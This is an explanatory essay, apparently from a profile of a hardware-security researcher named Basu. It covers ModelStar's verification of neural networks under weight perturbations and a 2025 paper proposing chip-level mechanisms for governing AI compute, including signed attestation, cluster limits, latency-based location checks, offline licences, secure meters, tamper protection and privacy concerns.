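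ModelStar describes the possible outputs of a layer as a star set:

y = c + α<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub> + … + α<sub>m</sub>v<sub>m</sub>

Here c is the normal output, each α is the unknown change in one weight, and each v is the effect of that change on the output. For example, an output with inputs 2 and 3 and weights 1 and −1 is normally −1. If each weight can move by up to 0.1 in either direction, the output becomes −1 + 2α<sub>1</sub> + 3α<sub>2</sub>, which lies between −1.5 and −0.5. The formula has a separate term for each weight's change, so later layers can account for which weight caused which change in the output.

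ModelStar's set is exact for the first altered layer. For later steps that are not simple sums, such as replacing negative numbers with 0, ModelStar has to use a somewhat larger set than the true one. A successful check still proves that the network is safe, but a failed check does not show that it is unsafe.

In one test on handwritten digits, the researchers let all 802,816 weights in the first layer vary by up to 0.03% of the spread between the layer's smallest and largest weights. ModelStar verified 189 of 200 images, compared with 52 for an earlier method. The extra precision can take a lot of computing. For VGG19, a much larger image network, verification with a 1% change allowed in one layer took an average of two hours per image on a 64-core machine.

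The guarantee applies to the chosen input and intervals. *NNV3* (2026) presents a verification tool that now includes ModelStar for two common layer types and can also let the input vary. The intervals in the digit test were much smaller than the change a bit flip causes. Flipping even the lowest bit of an 8-bit weight changes the weight by at least 0.39% of the spread of the layer's weights, and flipping the top bit changes it by at least half the spread. ModelStar can give a single weight an interval wide enough to include such a flip, but the proof would then cover flips in only that weight.

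## The 2025 paper on verifying AI development through hardware

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs), which are functions secured in AI hardware that report on or limit its use to serve a policy goal. The paper deals with owners who may want their chips to misreport what they do, whereas in most of Basu's security research the attacker is an outsider and the chip's owner wants the defences to work. It contains proposals and open research questions, with no experiments or prototype.

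The case for verifying through hardware is that chips are physical objects that come from a handful of companies, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. Inspecting the AI models themselves is not yet a good alternative. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a short advisory brief, current techniques for understanding a model's inner workings are inadequate for reliably proving anything about it to another party.

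### How Basu came to the paper

The paper came out of an August 2024 workshop for researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. O'Gara and colleagues do not name the organiser or the place, but it was probably the compute governance workshop that the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, held on 15 August 2024. According to the Center's year-end newsletter, *AISN #45* (2024), 20 people attended that workshop, 14 of them professors specialising in hardware security, and a white paper on the findings was forthcoming. Will Hodgkins, one of the governance paper's lead authors, was at the Center.

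Aidan O'Gara, Gabriel Kulp and Hodgkins are marked as equal contributors, and Basu is seventh of the ten authors. It is not publicly known who invited him, whether he attended the workshop, or which parts of the paper he wrote.

He had already worked with one co-author, Aydin Aysu of North Carolina State University, on *SeqL+* (Potluri, Kundu and colleagues, 2022), a five-author paper about protecting chip designs from theft. It studies logic locking, which adds circuits that make a chip work correctly only with a secret key. Thieves can try to work out the key through the scan chain, a set of test connections that gives access to the chip's internal state, so designers scramble what the scan chain reveals. The governance paper's licensing proposal also involves a chip that needs a key, but for a different purpose.

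O'Gara and colleagues had a ten-minute spotlight talk on 19 July 2025 at ICML's Workshop on Technical AI Governance.

### Signed reports of computing work

If a rule required developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, a regulator would normally have to trust the developer's own figure. O'Gara and colleagues propose attestation instead, in which a device produces a cryptographically signed statement about its own state or activity.

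The chip first generates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key in a security module and gives the public key to the verifier. While the chip runs, meters record its clock cycles or some other measure of work. Ideally the readings go to a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of the processor where the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter programs or data. The security module signs the readings with the private key. The verifier then uses the public key to check that the report came from that chip and that nobody has changed it since.

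A valid signature doesn't prove that the count was right. If someone has corrupted the meter, the chip will sign a false number.

The same process could cover more than totals. A chip could report whether its workload looks like AI training, based on signs such as steady use near full capacity and typical patterns of communication between chips. A developer could also prove, without handing over the model, that it had run a particular safety test or left certain data out of the training set. These claims are harder to verify than a count. A chip's owner can disguise its workload, much as malware authors can disguise the activity that Basu's detectors look for.

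A verifier also learns little from a single chip's report. A chip that sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100, would need almost 8,000 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but a cluster of 30,000 such chips would need about 96 days. Each chip in the cluster would accurately report only one thirty-thousandth of the total, so the verifier has to know which chips worked together.

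### Verifying which chips work together

Training a large model requires very fast connections between chips, so a record of those connections would show how large the training cluster was. Regulators could also limit the connections if they judged the risk high enough.

In one design, the manufacturer assembles a fixed set of chips that communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. The chips test for unauthorised changes and stop working if they find any. In the other design, each chip has a cryptographic identity, checks the identities of its neighbours before exchanging data, and connects to no more chips than its cap allows. Only an authorised body, such as a regulator, can change the cap.

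The fixed set is simpler, but chips in large clusters fail regularly, and replacing one changes a group that is supposed to stay the same. A cap is more flexible, but an attacker could target the channel used to adjust it.

It is also unclear which part of the cluster should do the checking. Management software has the most information about the cluster, but an owner can alter it relatively easily. A network switch is harder to alter but only has information about the devices connected to it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic between chips, so that whoever issues the keys controls how many chips can work together. Developers would have their own reason to want this, because it would also protect models from theft. The H100 can encrypt its connection to the computer's main processor, but encrypting its direct links to other AI chips would require extra hardware. Nvidia advertises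 encryption on those links for Blackwell, the next generation.

Decentralised training could undermine both designs. If developers learn to train strong models across distant sites with slow connections, limits on fast connections will matter less, and verifiers will find it harder to tell how many clusters are contributing to one model. Location checks and licences depend less on how chips are connected.

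### Checking location by response time

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and smugglers have moved many of them to restricted countries. A location check would let an owner show that a chip is still where it should be.

A server in a known place sends the chip an unpredictable message. The chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server measures how long the reply took. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so the time sets a limit on the distance. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, or 0.01 seconds, the limit is

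200,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,000 km

The calculation divides by two because the signal travels both ways. The chip is probably much closer than 1,000 km, because cables rarely run straight and equipment adds delay. Several servers in different places each give a circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

A slow reply makes the circle bigger but cannot make a distant chip look close. A regulator can cautiously treat the chip as possibly being in a restricted country until a better measurement rules that out. Replies that arrive faster than the regulator's model predicts are more serious, because many location methods estimate distance from typical internet delays, and an unusually direct connection then makes a chip seem closer than it is. A limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum avoids this problem, but it increases the 1,000 km in the example to 1,500 km.

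Longview Philanthropy, which offered $2 million to $10 million in grants for research on HEMs, asked for accuracy of roughly 100 to 500 km in locating chips. That should be enough to distinguish Texas from Shanghai, but it may not show which side of a border a chip is on. Small delays inside the computer matter because 100 km of fibre adds only one millisecond to the round-trip time. Longview mentioned an early prototype that still relied on the computer's main processor being trustworthy, and wanted the AI chip to sign the replies itself.

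The method fails if the owner can copy the chip's private key, because another device could then answer in the chip's place. It also conflicts with airgapping, the practice of keeping a data centre off the internet for security.

### Licences that run out

The strictest proposal is offline licensing, in which a chip needs a digital licence to run at full capacity. James Petrie, a co-author who was then at the Future of Life Institute, had described a detailed version in 2024.

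The licence provider writes and signs a licence for a certain amount of work. The chip checks the signature against the provider's public key, which the manufacturer stored in memory that nobody can alter. The licence contains the chip's identity number, so it does not work on other chips, and a serial number, so it cannot be used twice. The chip then runs normally while a meter counts its work. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner installs a new licence.

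Petrie argued for counting clock cycles, which are easy to track and roughly reflect the amount of computing. For a chip that runs at 1.8 billion cycles per second, a licence for 30 days of continuous use would cover about 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. Smaller allowances would give regulators tighter control, but owners would have to renew them more often, possibly across hundreds of thousands of chips. An owner could also save up licences and use them all at once, so O'Gara and colleagues discuss adding a secure clock and an expiry date.

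Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors. Cheating on a commercial licence mostly costs the manufacturer money, but a government using licences to control a rival's AI development would face much better-funded attackers.

### Secure meters and Basu's earlier work

Licences and signed reports both rely on accurate counts. AI chips already have performance counters, but engineers use them for debugging and speeding up programs, so users can control and reset them. O'Gara and colleagues propose tamper-resistant "secure meters" that would count similar events. Users could not change the totals, and the meters would reset only under specified conditions, such as licence renewal.

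Some totals also have to survive a loss of power, or an owner could clear them by switching the chip off. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow and wears out if the chip writes to it too often. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving these totals at intervals, perhaps hourly, and adding a capacitor that stores enough energy for one last save when the power fails.

This part of the paper is closest to Basu's earlier research. His malware detectors and COPPTCHA use hardware activity to infer what a program is doing, and RPI lists a 2021 paper by Kuruvila, Basu and two others on "ready-made" and "tailor-made" performance counters. He may well have contributed to the discussion of meters, but that is an inference from his expertise. O'Gara and colleagues cite none of his papers, and their list of things to meter comes from a 2024 report by Kulp and others at RAND, a US research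 institute. The security problem also differs, because a secure meter has to stay accurate when the machine's owner wants it to be wrong, while a malware detector needs counters informative enough to tell programs apart.

### When the owner is the adversary

An owner who wants to cheat may have years alone with the chip, a well-equipped laboratory and the backing of a government.

O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that existing TEEs were not built for this kind of verification. Cloud companies use them to run customers' programs without being able to read the customers' data, and their physical protection is not designed for an untrusted operator whom nobody inspects. Researchers have also found ways to make them leak information. Because TEEs can also slow AI workloads, O'Gara and colleagues suggest that simpler parts might be enough, such as a small module that only handles keys and signatures,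 combined with secure meters. A smaller component is easier to check thoroughly, and engineers might be able to prove parts of it secure with formal methods.

The paper distinguishes several levels of physical protection. Tamper-proof hardware would defeat every relevant attacker, while tamper-resistant hardware only makes an attack too expensive for some of them. Tamper-evident hardware leaves signs of an attack that an inspector can find quickly, but does not stop the attack. Tamper-respondent hardware reacts when it detects an attack, for example by deleting its keys.

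One idea for detecting tampering is to derive the chip's key from its enclosure. The enclosure has tiny, random manufacturing variations, and the chip calculates the key from measurements of them. If someone opens the enclosure, the measurements change and the chip can no longer produce the key. This works even when the power is off. Vincent Immler, another co-author, helped develop such an enclosure in 2018.

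Much of this technology was designed for smart cards and other small devices. An AI chip uses hundreds of watts, so its enclosure has to release heat while still keeping attackers out. It also has to avoid false alarms. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have nearly three a day, and any of them could interrupt training or disable an expensive chip.

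These difficulties make tamper evidence attractive as an earlier goal. The think tank CNAS called it a promising and relatively feasible next step in its January 2024 report *Secure, Governable Chips*. Longview used the report's three kinds of adversary to explain where tamper evidence would help most. Ordinary companies not looking for ways to cheat can be checked without special hardware. A hostile state that does not mind being caught can probably defeat any protection. Adversaries between these two would cheat only if they expected to get away with it, so a good chance of detection could deter them.

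I think this argument is convincing for data centres that inspectors can visit.

Relying on inspections is weaker for smuggled chips, because nobody can inspect a chip whose location is unknown. O'Gara and colleagues would prefer features that prevent tampering altogether, partly because there are limits to how thorough inspections can be.

### Privacy and the Clipper chip

A chip that reports on its owner could also become a tool of surveillance. O'Gara and colleagues compare HEMs with the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s for telephones and similar equipment. The chip encrypted conversations but had a back door that let government agencies listen once they had established legal authority. Critics objected to the threat to privacy and found weaknesses in the technology, and the chip was never widely used. Nvidia used the same example in August 2025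 when it argued publicly against back doors and remote "kill switches" in its own chips.

The paper also raises concerns specific to AI. Reports could leak trade secrets or military information, and developers who learned of a rival's progress might speed up their own work. A central authority able to switch off chips could abuse that power, and attackers would have a strong reason to break into its systems.

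The authors respond mainly by keeping the scope narrow. High-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2023, so a scheme limited to them would not affect personal computers or phones. That could change if developers learn to train dangerous models on cheaper hardware, and the authors recommend reviewing the rules at least once a year.

They also want chips to disclose as little as possible, ideally with the owner's knowledge and consent. An export check, for instance, needs to establish which country a chip is in, but not which building. Chips could also enforce an agreed rule locally and send no report. This would protect information better, but it would not resolve the worry about control, because the chip would still restrict its owner. To address that, the authors suggest that chips accept rule changes only when several countries have approved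 them.

They also propose publishing the design of the mechanism, though not of the whole chip, so that owners can check what it does. This would help, but it would not prove that the manufactured chip matches the published design. Longview considered hidden back doors a potentially significant barrier to trust in HEMs. Basu's research on hardware Trojans is relevant because a buyer in one country would need some way to check a chip designed in another.

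### Developments since the paper

O'Gara and colleagues cite US Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the paper's publication. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to notify the European Commission when a model's training passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers calculate the total themselves. Signed reports from chips could make the figures more reliable, but the Act does not require them.

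In the United States, interest has shifted towards verifying where chips are. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk published in May 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, argued for time-limited licences and for circuits that prove a chip's location. The same month, members of both parties in Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which proposed mandatory location checks for exported AI chips. The bill left out most of what the paper covers, such as reports on training and limits on clusters.

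Chipmakers have begun to build some of the technology. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed software that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to Nvidia's servers. Customers choose whether to install it, so it mainly helps owners who want to show where their chips are.

Location checks can initially be added through software updates because the chips already have some of the necessary security features. O'Gara and colleagues favour such updates because new chip designs take years and companies are selling large numbers of chips without HEMs. But an update cannot add a protective enclosure or a meter that the chip lacks, so the measures that are quickest to deploy will tend to be the easiest for a determined owner to defeat.

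International agreements would need stronger evidence. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates, fairly optimistically, that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one scheme it describes, data centres would have separate hardware used only for verification, and both sides would check a shared data centre that could analyse sensitive information without revealing it. This would reduce the need to trust security features inside the AI chips, but governments would have to let foreign-approved equipment into some of their most sensitive facilities.
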